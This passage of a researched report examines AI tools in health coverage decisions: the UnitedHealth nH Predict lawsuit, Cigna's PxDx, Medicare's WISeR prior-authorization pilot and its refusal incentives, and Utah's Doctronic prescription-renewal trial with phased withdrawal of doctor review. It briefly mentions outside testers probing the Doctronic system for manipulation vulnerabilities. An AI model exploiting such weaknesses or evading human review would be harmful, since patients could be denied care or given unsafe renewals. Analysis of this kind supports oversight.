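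The plaintiffs should now get some of those records. UnitedHealth had asked to begin with a narrow question, whether nH Predict replaced its medical directors in the named plaintiffs' own cases, and then to seek judgment on that alone. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which Elkins issued on 9 March, requires the company to hand over:

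- its policies and staff training on nursing facility claims since January 2017, so that the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after the tool arrived;
- documents on the aims and design of nH Predict, including any that show whether UnitedHealth meant it to supplant doctors' decisions;
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care;
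- the work of its internal AI Review Board on the tool;
- the names of the staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

Elkins considered the tool's source code, data and rules irrelevant to the contract claims, so UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce them. The staff records are probably better evidence about oversight, since code can't show whether an employee felt free to ignore a forecast.

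The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The software came with naviHealth's staff and procedures, so it is unclear which of them caused the increase.

UnitedHealth told the court that it could not collect nearly nine years of records by the original deadline, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that Elkins granted an extra month. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and told both sides to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts more time and asked the parties to propose new dates for later steps. Georgetown Law's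 list of filings includes another scheduling order from 18 September.

### Why the "90% error rate" is an overturn rate

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate and counted on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but news reports and social media posts have repeated it as though it came from a test of the model.

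Appeals say very little about the other denials when so few people appeal. Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and o the overturn rate. If every appeal reaches the right answer, then

ao ≤ share of denials that were wrong ≤ ao + (1 − a)

With the complaint's figures, 10,000 denials lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which leaves 9,980 denials unappealed. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

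Knowing the true share of wrong denials would not be enough to calculate the model's error rate. That would also require counting the patients for whom the forecast was long enough and separating out the cases in which a clinician changed the outcome. A denial can also be reversed because of new medical evidence that neither the software nor the reviewer had at the start.

### The Inspector General's study

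Much better figures come from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 companies it studied covered 29.3 million people, or about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care.

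The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. For every 1,000 requests, that makes 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals. Nobody appealed the other 98 denials. By the formula above, between 17% and 99% of the denials were wrong. That range is still wide, but its lower end is much higher than the one from the complaint's figures.

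As with the tests that Dallas sent for rescoring, people probably appealed the denials they were most likely to overturn. An appeal also often includes fuller records than the original request, and an insurer might approve a doubtful case to avoid the cost of fighting it. These factors suggest that fewer than 95% of the unappealed denials were wrong. But some patients with strong cases may have been too sick to appeal, or had no family to help them. If only 30% of the 98 unappealed denials were wrong, 29 people per 1,000 would have missed care they were entitled to, which is more than the number who won on appeal. The Inspector General concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and expressed concern about unappealed denials.

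The insurers' denial rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%. For-profit plans denied 13% of requests and non-profits 8%, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. The rate was 40% for people already living in a nursing home who needed this more intensive care, compared with 11% for everyone else.

naviHealth processed half of all the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. For UnitedHealth as an insurer, the figure was 99.7%, according to Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

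The study compared requests by who processed them and did not measure what nH Predict contributed, but some coverage has treated its results as findings about the algorithm. The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors*, for example, reported that companies using the algorithm had higher denial rates. The study also looked at requests to enter a nursing facility, whereas the *Lokken* plaintiffs mainly complain that UnitedHealth ended stays too early, the decision that a forecast of length of stay would most directly affect.

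naviHealth also denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, again higher rates than those of insurers or other contractors. In the *Lokken* case, the court accepted UnitedHealth's sworn statement that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either kind of care. Something else must therefore explain these high denial rates, such as naviHealth's guidelines, its staff's incentives or the mix of patients, and the same thing could explain part of the gap for nursing facilities.

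Insurers also reversed a much smaller share of appealed denials in those settings. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports rates of 36% for long-term acute care and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. The much higher rate for nursing facilities, 95%, suggests that first reviews of those requests were unusually poor, often lacked important records, or both.

HHS OIG recommended that the federal agency that runs Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor, and find out why first reviews of nursing facility requests fail so often. The agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations about nursing facilities. If the agency also recorded which software each reviewer saw and whether the reviewer followed it, the data could begin to separate the algorithm's effect from the contractor's.

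### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's disputed PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system applies fixed rules to claims, usually for care that patients have already received. It checks whether Cigna's coverage policy accepts a claim's diagnosis code for the procedure. If not, the system sends the claim to a Cigna medical director, a doctor who can sign off on a denial.

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) made PxDx public in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, an investigation for ProPublica. A former Cigna doctor told them, "We literally click and submit." According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, the investigation found that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours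 at five minutes per claim.

Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarised its case, the company says that PxDx speeds up approvals and that medical directors review the procedure, diagnosis code, relevant policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also says that its letters give patients the reasons for a denial and explain how to appeal, and that its doctors reverse denials when they receive evidence of medical need.

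Doctors may have checked claims even if their average time per claim was very short. A doctor who spends one minute confirming that 50 claims for the same test all lack an accepted diagnosis averages 1.2 seconds per claim. That check may be enough to confirm that the software applied a simple rule correctly, but only the medical record could show that a clinic entered the wrong code or that a patient had an unusual reason for needing the test. The plaintiffs say Cigna promised its members that a doctor would judge medical necessity.

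The lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, is before a federal court in California. In March 2025 the court dismissed the main claim for unpaid benefits and removed half of the named plaintiffs. According to Cigna, the plaintiffs couldn't point to anything in their plans that required coverage of their claims or prohibited a system like PxDx. Two claims survived. One alleges that Cigna failed to act in members' interests, as required by the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on private employers' benefit plans. The other is under California's unfair competition law. By August 2026 the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) listed only two named plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch.

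Hoff (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of 3 million people. They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case, and that Cigna treated everyone alike by denying claims in bulk without individual review. Cigna says that the reasons for denial differed with each service and claim, that some members appealed and others didn't, and that many never had to pay a bill. Workday could make a similar argument against its applicants' collective action.

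### Where insurers use language models

In a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states, 84% said they used AI or machine learning for tasks that included prior authorization and disease management, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF. That figure covers older predictive models as well as language models, so it doesn't show how many insurers use a language model to assess requests.

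UnitedHealth plans to spend $3 billion on AI over 2026 and 2027, and its staff can use 117 large language models, according to The Spokesman-Review. Its AI systems read summaries of medical charts aloud to nurses on their way to patients' homes and analyse millions of customer calls for the causes of complaints. In one trial, AI agents phone doctors' offices to book appointments. Sandeep Dadlani, who runs the company's data and technology division, told reporters, "We only approve using AI. We never deny using AI." He said that almost 99% of the company's AI applications are administrative and that an internal board reviews new uses.

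A rule like that prevents fully automatic denials, but AI can still influence the denials that people make. If a system approves some requests and sends the rest to clinicians, the clinicians know that it declined to approve every case they review, and may start to treat this as evidence against the patient. Chart summaries written by a language model could also influence denials. If a summary left out that a patient couldn't stand without help, an insurer's medical director might refuse rehabilitation in good faith. To guard against this, the reviewer would need to read the underlying record before denying care, so the insurer would save less time by using AI.

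Clinicians also use language models to write up visits and prepare authorization requests, and patients can use them to draft appeals from their medical records and plan documents. If easier drafting raised the appeal rate for nursing facility denials from 18% to 50%, insurers would have to reconsider 60 denials per 1,000 requests instead of 22. But insurers might respond by automating their review of appeals as well.

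### What the law requires of the reviewer

Federal regulations issued in 2023 bar Medicare Advantage insurers from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and require a health professional to review any denial based on medical necessity. These requirements were not yet in effect during Lokken's stay. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, is testing AI for some prior authorization decisions in six states.

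State laws, including recent ones on AI in these reviews such as California's SB 1120, add duties for the insurers they cover. KFF reports that California requires insurers to periodically assess and revise their AI tools for accuracy. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case cite another California provision, which they read as requiring licensed physicians, not computers, to decide medical necessity. In Illinois, only a "clinical peer" may deny care as medically unnecessary, and an automated process may not be the sole basis for the denial. Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorization to base the decision on the patient's clinical history. Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI, and the Texas insurance commissioner can inspect an automated system at any time.

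These laws mostly specify who must make the decision and what they must consider. The main requirements KFF identifies do not include a minimum time per case, a duty to open the medical record or a ban on targets like the one alleged at naviHealth. A doctor who approves a batch of denials after looking only at codes would satisfy a rule requiring a licensed professional's signature, but would probably breach one requiring attention to individual circumstances. A regulator would need records of what the doctor had opened in order to prove that breach. Texas can inspect a system, but this would reveal the breach only if inspectors also examined how people used the system.

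The state rules do not cover many patients, because most workers with insurance through an employer belong to self-insured plans, in which the employer pays for the care itself. ERISA exempts those plans from most state insurance law. It requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but regulators have not yet explained what that means when software helps to decide. The US Department of Labor has, however, challenged bulk denials, accusing a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims without considering medical necessity in each case. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients.

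Congress could also weaken state protections. The Trump administration has asked it to override state AI laws that the administration considers "cumbersome" while preserving general consumer protection laws. The proposal doesn't mention insurance claims, so if Congress agreed, courts might have to decide whether a requirement that a doctor review a denial is a rule about AI or an ordinary health insurance rule.

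## Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization

Traditional Medicare, unlike the private Medicare Advantage plans, has rarely made doctors ask permission before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began testing prior authorization in six states. In the pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, technology companies use AI and clinicians to review requests for certain procedures. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

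The pilot began with 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, or of little benefit to patients. They include epidural steroid injections for pain, fusion of bones in the neck, implanted nerve stimulators, keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Emergency care is exempt. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, one company covers each of the six states: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

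Medicare had some reason to scrutinise these services. Skin substitutes alone cost it $10.3 billion in 2024, and the average price per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. But KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that prior authorization has no direct effect on prices, which caused most of the growth in spending. CMS has addressed prices separately by standardising what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide.

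Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* quotes CMS's assurance that licensed clinicians make all recommendations for non-payment. No such rule applies to approvals, so software can approve a request without a clinician.

### From request to appeal

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) contains the agency's instructions to the companies for handling requests. If a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient an epidural injection, the doctor sends the patient's records to Innovaccer, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. Innovaccer checks that the doctor, patient and procedure fall within the pilot. It dismisses the request if they don't, or if essential information such as a valid Medicare number is missing.

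Nobody considers medical need before dismissing a request, and the clinician rule doesn't cover dismissals. Innovaccer told Ohio doctors in August 2026 that it had logged 45,000 cases since May and dismissed about 22% of them, or nearly 10,000, according to the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). Many of the doctors whose requests were dismissed may not have needed approval, but software that misread a faxed Medicare number could also stop a valid request before any clinician saw it.

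If the request passes these checks, software and clinicians compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. CMS expects a decision within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. An approval lasts 120 days. A clinician must review the request and confirm that it doesn't meet the criteria before the company can refuse it, and the company must explain any refusal in detail.

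The doctor can add evidence and resubmit the request any number of times. When resubmitting, the doctor can also ask to discuss the case with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition. This is a useful safeguard when a patient's records were incomplete, though each round takes time.

A formal appeal is possible only after treatment. The doctor must first give the injection and submit a claim, which Medicare will automatically deny because of the earlier refusal. The doctor can then appeal the denial. If the doctor won't risk going unpaid, the patient has no formal appeal, and the only option is to resubmit the authorization request.

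Doctors may also skip prior authorization, treat the patient and send in the claim. Medicare then suspends payment while the company requests the records, which the doctor has 45 days to supply. A clinician decides whether the treatment met the criteria. The doctor avoids the wait before treatment but may not be paid.

### What a company earns from a refusal

CMS calculates the payment for each qualifying refusal of a prior authorization request as follows:

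payment = 0.25 × q × (1 − h) × B

B is the average amount Medicare recently spent in that area when a patient received the service, excluding the patient's own share. The discount h is the proportion of claims for the service in that state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the pilot. CMS subtracts it because Medicare would have made those savings anyway. The quality multiplier q is 1 for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 0.95 for one that earns 60–84%, and 0.90 for one that earns less.

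A company earns nothing for approving a request. If Medicare typically spends $1,000 on a service and denied 10% of claims for it in 2025, refusing a request earns the company 0.25 × 0.9 × $1,000 = $225 with a good quality score, or $202.50 with the worst score.

Published figures for the company's share differ. Courthouse News quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, as saying it is up to 20%. The 25% rate comes from CMS's guide, which reflects a later amendment to the companies' participation agreements. If the guide conflicts with the agreements, the agreements apply.

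A company loses its payment for a refusal if the doctor wins approval by resubmitting within 120 days or later wins an appeal. The company also pays for the review of every resubmission and can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents these rules as deterrents to wrongful refusals. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot.

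These rules do much less to deter a wrongful refusal that nobody pursues. Let r be the chance that the doctor gets a refusal reversed, and c the company's expected cost of handling any resubmissions. Then:

expected gain from refusing = (1 − r) × payment − c

If the payment is $225, the chance of reversal is 40% and the expected cost is $30, the company gains $105 on average by refusing. It would lose money on average only if the chance of reversal exceeded about 87%. Few people appealed private insurers' nursing facility denials, though resubmitting a request is easier than appealing and may be more common.

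The quality multiplier does little to discourage refusals. A company with the worst score can match the income of one with the best by making about 11% more refusals that qualify for payment (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article that campaigns against the pilot.

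Doctors have the opposite incentive, because traditional Medicare pays them for each procedure, so some outside check is reasonable. But CMS could pay for that check differently. It already reimburses the regional claims contractors for the cost of their reviews (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*), and a reviewer paid this way earns no more from a refusal than from an approval.

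CMS relies on a licensed clinician to protect patients from the company's interest in refusing requests. But the clinician works for the company, and CMS's published formula covers only what the company earns, not how it pays or manages its clinicians. Clinicians could approve or refuse requests without personal consequences if they had a fixed salary and no targets, but not if their managers tracked refusals. In a similar arrangement, naviHealth staff allegedly had to keep nursing stays close to a forecast.

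The incentive doesn't fully explain how often the companies refuse requests, because they all work under the same formula but their approval rates differ widely. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* reports that 47% of decisions in Washington up to 30 March were approvals. In Texas, officials estimated that 62% of requests succeeded at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Innovaccer reported an approval rate of about 80% in Ohio in August. The figures cover different periods and probably different mixes of procedures, but some of the gap may well come from how each company reads records and applies the criteria.

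### What the released records contain

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. It published about 1,000 pages in September, and in October *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 additional pages.

The records mostly cover the pilot's first three months. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These totals don't show how many patients went without care, since companies can refuse a request over missing paperwork and doctors can resubmit it.

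About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and hadn't been fully tested. The company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, and blamed CMS for refusing to postpone the start. The clinician rule allowed this because it covers only refusals. Automatic approval would have spared patients wrongful refusals, but the review would have saved Medicare nothing during that time.

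CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson describes the letters:

- Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them for 23 days.
- Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.
- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned whether its pattern of denials followed the programme's guidance.
- Innovaccer's online portal was still not working on 5 February, a month after it should have opened. CMS demanded a plan to correct this and threatened to withhold payments.

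Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter replied that it had joined about a month after the others and was meeting its deadlines by 28 February. It said the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review. The release contains no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. In its August presentation, Innovaccer said there had been substantially more cases than it expected.

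Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* says the company joined the pilot because it believed it could do the work quickly, accurately and respectfully. Virtix's blank letters were a serious failure because they made its refusals hard to contest. A doctor who doesn't know why Virtix refused a request can't tell which evidence to add.

### Harm from delay

Senator Cantwell's office reported in April that the University of Washington's hospitals were waiting 15 to 20 days for decisions that had taken one to three days before the pilot, and that almost 100 of their patients were waiting for epidural injections to treat pain. Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington who could not walk because of back pain, waited three weeks for Virtix to refuse an injection and four more weeks for approval.

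Most of the documented delays came from broken portals, letters that companies didn't send and a launch only six months after CMS announced the pilot. A new approval requirement introduced that quickly could have caused similar delays even if people had done all the reviewing. The payment formula doesn't reward delay, since companies earn nothing for an undecided request. But slow decisions cost a company at most 10% of its payments unless CMS takes stronger action, so companies have little financial reason to hire enough staff.

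Showing that AI caused a wrongful refusal would require evidence that the software misread a record or misjudged a case and that the clinician followed it. The published accounts of the records don't identify such a case. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* plausibly argue that busy clinicians often defer to AI, but nobody has measured this in the pilot. CMS could start by asking independent clinicians to review a random sample of Virtix's refusals, with access to the patients' records but not the software's output.

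### What kind of AI the companies use

According to EFF, the released files include the six companies' applications to join the pilot, but public descriptions of their systems remain sparse. Innovaccer, which has given the most detail, says it uses "multiple AI tools", has tuned AI to find specific information in patients' charts, and is adopting better software for converting scanned pages into text. Large language models are suited to finding facts in free-text notes, but Innovaccer doesn't specify in its presentation whether it uses one.

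Cohere says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care, a policy like UnitedHealth's. Common Dreams' *Trove of Documents Exposes Secret Palantir Role in Medicare's AI Pilot Program* reports that Zyter's application describes software infrastructure from the data company Palantir, but this detail doesn't show how the system judges a request. Virtix says only that its process compares clinical documents with Medicare's criteria, and doesn't explain which part a person does.

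EFF had asked for any tests of the systems for accuracy, bias and hallucination (inventing facts). In September, EFF still described the companies' AI as largely unknown. CMS also hasn't published how long clinicians spend on each refusal, whether they see the software's recommendation before reading the records, or how often they disagree with it. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether clinicians meaningfully oversee the software or simply accept its recommendations.

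### The fall in procedures

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University measured the pilot's effect on how much care patients received. They used a database of more than 310 million patient records to count how often traditional Medicare patients received the listed services in each state and month. The medical journal *JAMA* published their research letter online on 26 October (summarised in HealthDay, 2026).

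Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured the change in the six pilot states between 2024–25 and the first half of 2026, then subtracted the change in the rest of the country over the same period. For example, if procedures had fallen by 17% in the pilot states and 2% elsewhere, the estimated effect would have been a fall of 15 percentage points. This removes the influence of national trends, provided the two groups would have changed in the same way without the pilot.

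Epidural injections fell by 109.6 a month, or 15.0%, and the other listed services by 56.3 a month, or 19.5%. If these are averages per state, they amount to about 6,000 fewer procedures in the database over six months. TechTarget reports no significant change in services that didn't need approval, which makes it less likely that something else in those states caused the fall.

Neprash said the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed, because a procedure postponed from June to August would count as missing in data that end in June. Some doctors may also have stopped requesting procedures they expected the companies to refuse, and the patients affected would not appear in any count of refusals.

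The study can't isolate the effect of AI either, because the pilot introduced the approval requirement, the companies, their financial incentives and their software at the same time. To separate these effects, CMS could assign some companies to review requests without AI, or pay some a fixed fee per review, and compare the results. Arnold Ventures, a foundation, funded the research, and one of the researchers disclosed ties to a health insurer, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts.

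### The pilot in Congress

Opponents have tried to repeal the pilot and to cut off its funding. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS's announcement of the pilot was a rule that the agency should have submitted to Congress (decision reprinted in the Congressional Record, 2026). The decision allowed Democrats to force votes on repeal, but repeal would also need the president's signature, according to *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot* in Becker's Hospital Review. The Senate rejected the attempt by 46 votes to 50 on 16 July, along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

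On 9 June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment that would bar CMS from spending federal money on the pilot, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The spending bill containing the amendment stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary funding law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could still stop the pilot. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

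CMS may expand the pilot if it continues. A June 2025 planning document lists possible additions, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. A delay of several weeks, like those in Washington, would be far more dangerous for a cancer patient than for most people awaiting the procedures the pilot now covers.

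## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by an AI system

In a trial that Utah began in the winter of 2025–26, an AI system made by Doctronic, a health technology company, decides whether to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes Doctronic's technology as based on a large language model. Doctors initially check every renewal, and the state plans to phase out these checks. Medicare's pilot also lets software approve requests without a clinician, who must confirm every refusal, but in Utah's trial approval is the riskier decision because a mistake can keep a patient on a drug that is no longer safe.

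### From pill bottle to renewal

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025. It was published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) and includes Doctronic's description of each step in a renewal. The patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside verification company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name on the label to the patient and reads the drug and dose. It then checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and refers the case to a Utah doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.

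Next, the system asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether they have had side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any monitoring tests they were due to have. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either authorises a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment or change a dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to one. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the price as $4 per renewal.

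The contract listed 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excluded controlled substances and, according to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches. Some of the remaining drugs, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, can do serious harm. In May 2026 the office proposed that Doctronic ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of either drug, and require recent laboratory results and regular visits to a doctor.

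### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. Under the contract, the state's licensing division won't treat the AI's renewals as unlawful conduct if Doctronic follows the terms. The division also won't enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic's doctors merely because they are the named prescribers of renewals made in reliance on the AI. This protection covers only doctors who don't deal directly with the patient.

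Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the doctor approves it either directly or through a protocol that doctors have set for the AI. In the later stages, a doctor could therefore be named as the prescriber of a renewal that no doctor had examined. That would be a solely automated decision, and the waiver removes the threat of professional discipline as a reason for the doctor to check it. The office also says licensing standards for responsible clinicians are unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the waiver.

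The contract preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the trial. It now says companies may not broadly disclaim liability and must either insure against AI-related malpractice or cover the cost themselves. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said courts had not yet settled whether the company has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor.

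Federal law could also have been an obstacle, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### How doctors withdraw

The contract divides the trial into three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
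| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Accounts of phase one differ because the state changed the rule. The signed contract set a total of 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review reported a threshold of 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and the office has since confirmed that it amended the contract to say this. Each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves. The contract lists nine classes of drugs, so if these are the groups, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

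The amendment makes phase one much more informative. Under the original rule, most of the 250 patients might have been taking drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol, and blood thinners could have moved to phase two with hardly any cases reviewed. Even with drugs grouped by class, a rarely used drug might have no cases reviewed, because the cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs and 250 prescriptions would average only about six per drug.

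The office says that AI tools in its clinical trials must usually reach a set rate of agreement with doctors before supervision is relaxed. Doctronic's original contract lists agreement as one of the measures for phase one but doesn't set a minimum rate, so officials must decide whether the results are good enough after seeing them.

In phase two, a doctor can still correct a mistake, but the patient may already have collected the drug and started taking it. In phase three, doctors will not see most renewals, so they will miss most individual mistakes, as with the rescoring of only 10% of essays in Massachusetts. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that 10% sampling would begin in phase two. That would be a much weaker check than the contract requires.

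The trial was still in phase one in October 2026. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that a doctor had to approve every renewal. Early headlines about AI prescribing without doctors therefore described a plan that had not yet been carried out. The contract's first term ended that month, and the office had to decide on any extension.

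Utah has meanwhile used the same sequence of 250 requests, 1,000 requests and then sampling in a trial by Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, which the office's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* describes. In October the state announced three more trials, including one in which Nolla Health's AI system can prescribe certain acne treatments for the first time. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that these trials also relax clinicians' oversight in phases.

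### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the other 31% overly cautious.

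The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 100 cases, 91% agreement would be consistent with a true rate from about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 cases, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. These percentages mean that for every 1,000 requests, the system recommended 720 renewals and the first doctor asked for more information on about 65 of them. The second doctor found renewal appropriate in about 43 of those 65, and both doctors wanted more information in the other 22.

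This procedure could only raise the agreement rate. Nobody reports a second review of the 655 renewals that the first doctor accepted, though another doctor might have questioned some of them. The 91% figure is therefore the fairer measure of how often a doctor agreed with the system. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That is encouraging, but it compares opinions based on the same limited information.

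The disagreements do not seem to have involved serious danger. About three months into the trial, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had used a published scale to rate the risk in these cases as none, minor or minor to moderate. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

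Utah has since started an independent review, which is an improvement on the original plan. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Mello, had noted that no such review was planned. Outside evaluators will also examine proposals for new trials.

### What small samples can prove

Even a perfect result in phase one would leave considerable uncertainty. If the system wrongly renews a share p of prescriptions, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

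p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Cases with no errors | Highest error rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 250 perfect cases, the true error rate could still be 1.2%, or 1,200 wrong renewals in every 100,000. A system that made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance of completing 250 cases without making one. Phase two considerably narrows the range of plausible error rates, but by then any mistakes reach patients.

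The calculation also depends on the reviewing doctors noticing every error. If they notice only half, 250 cases in which they found no errors are consistent with a true error rate of about 2.4%. Doctors may also be less likely to notice an error after seeing the system's recommendation.

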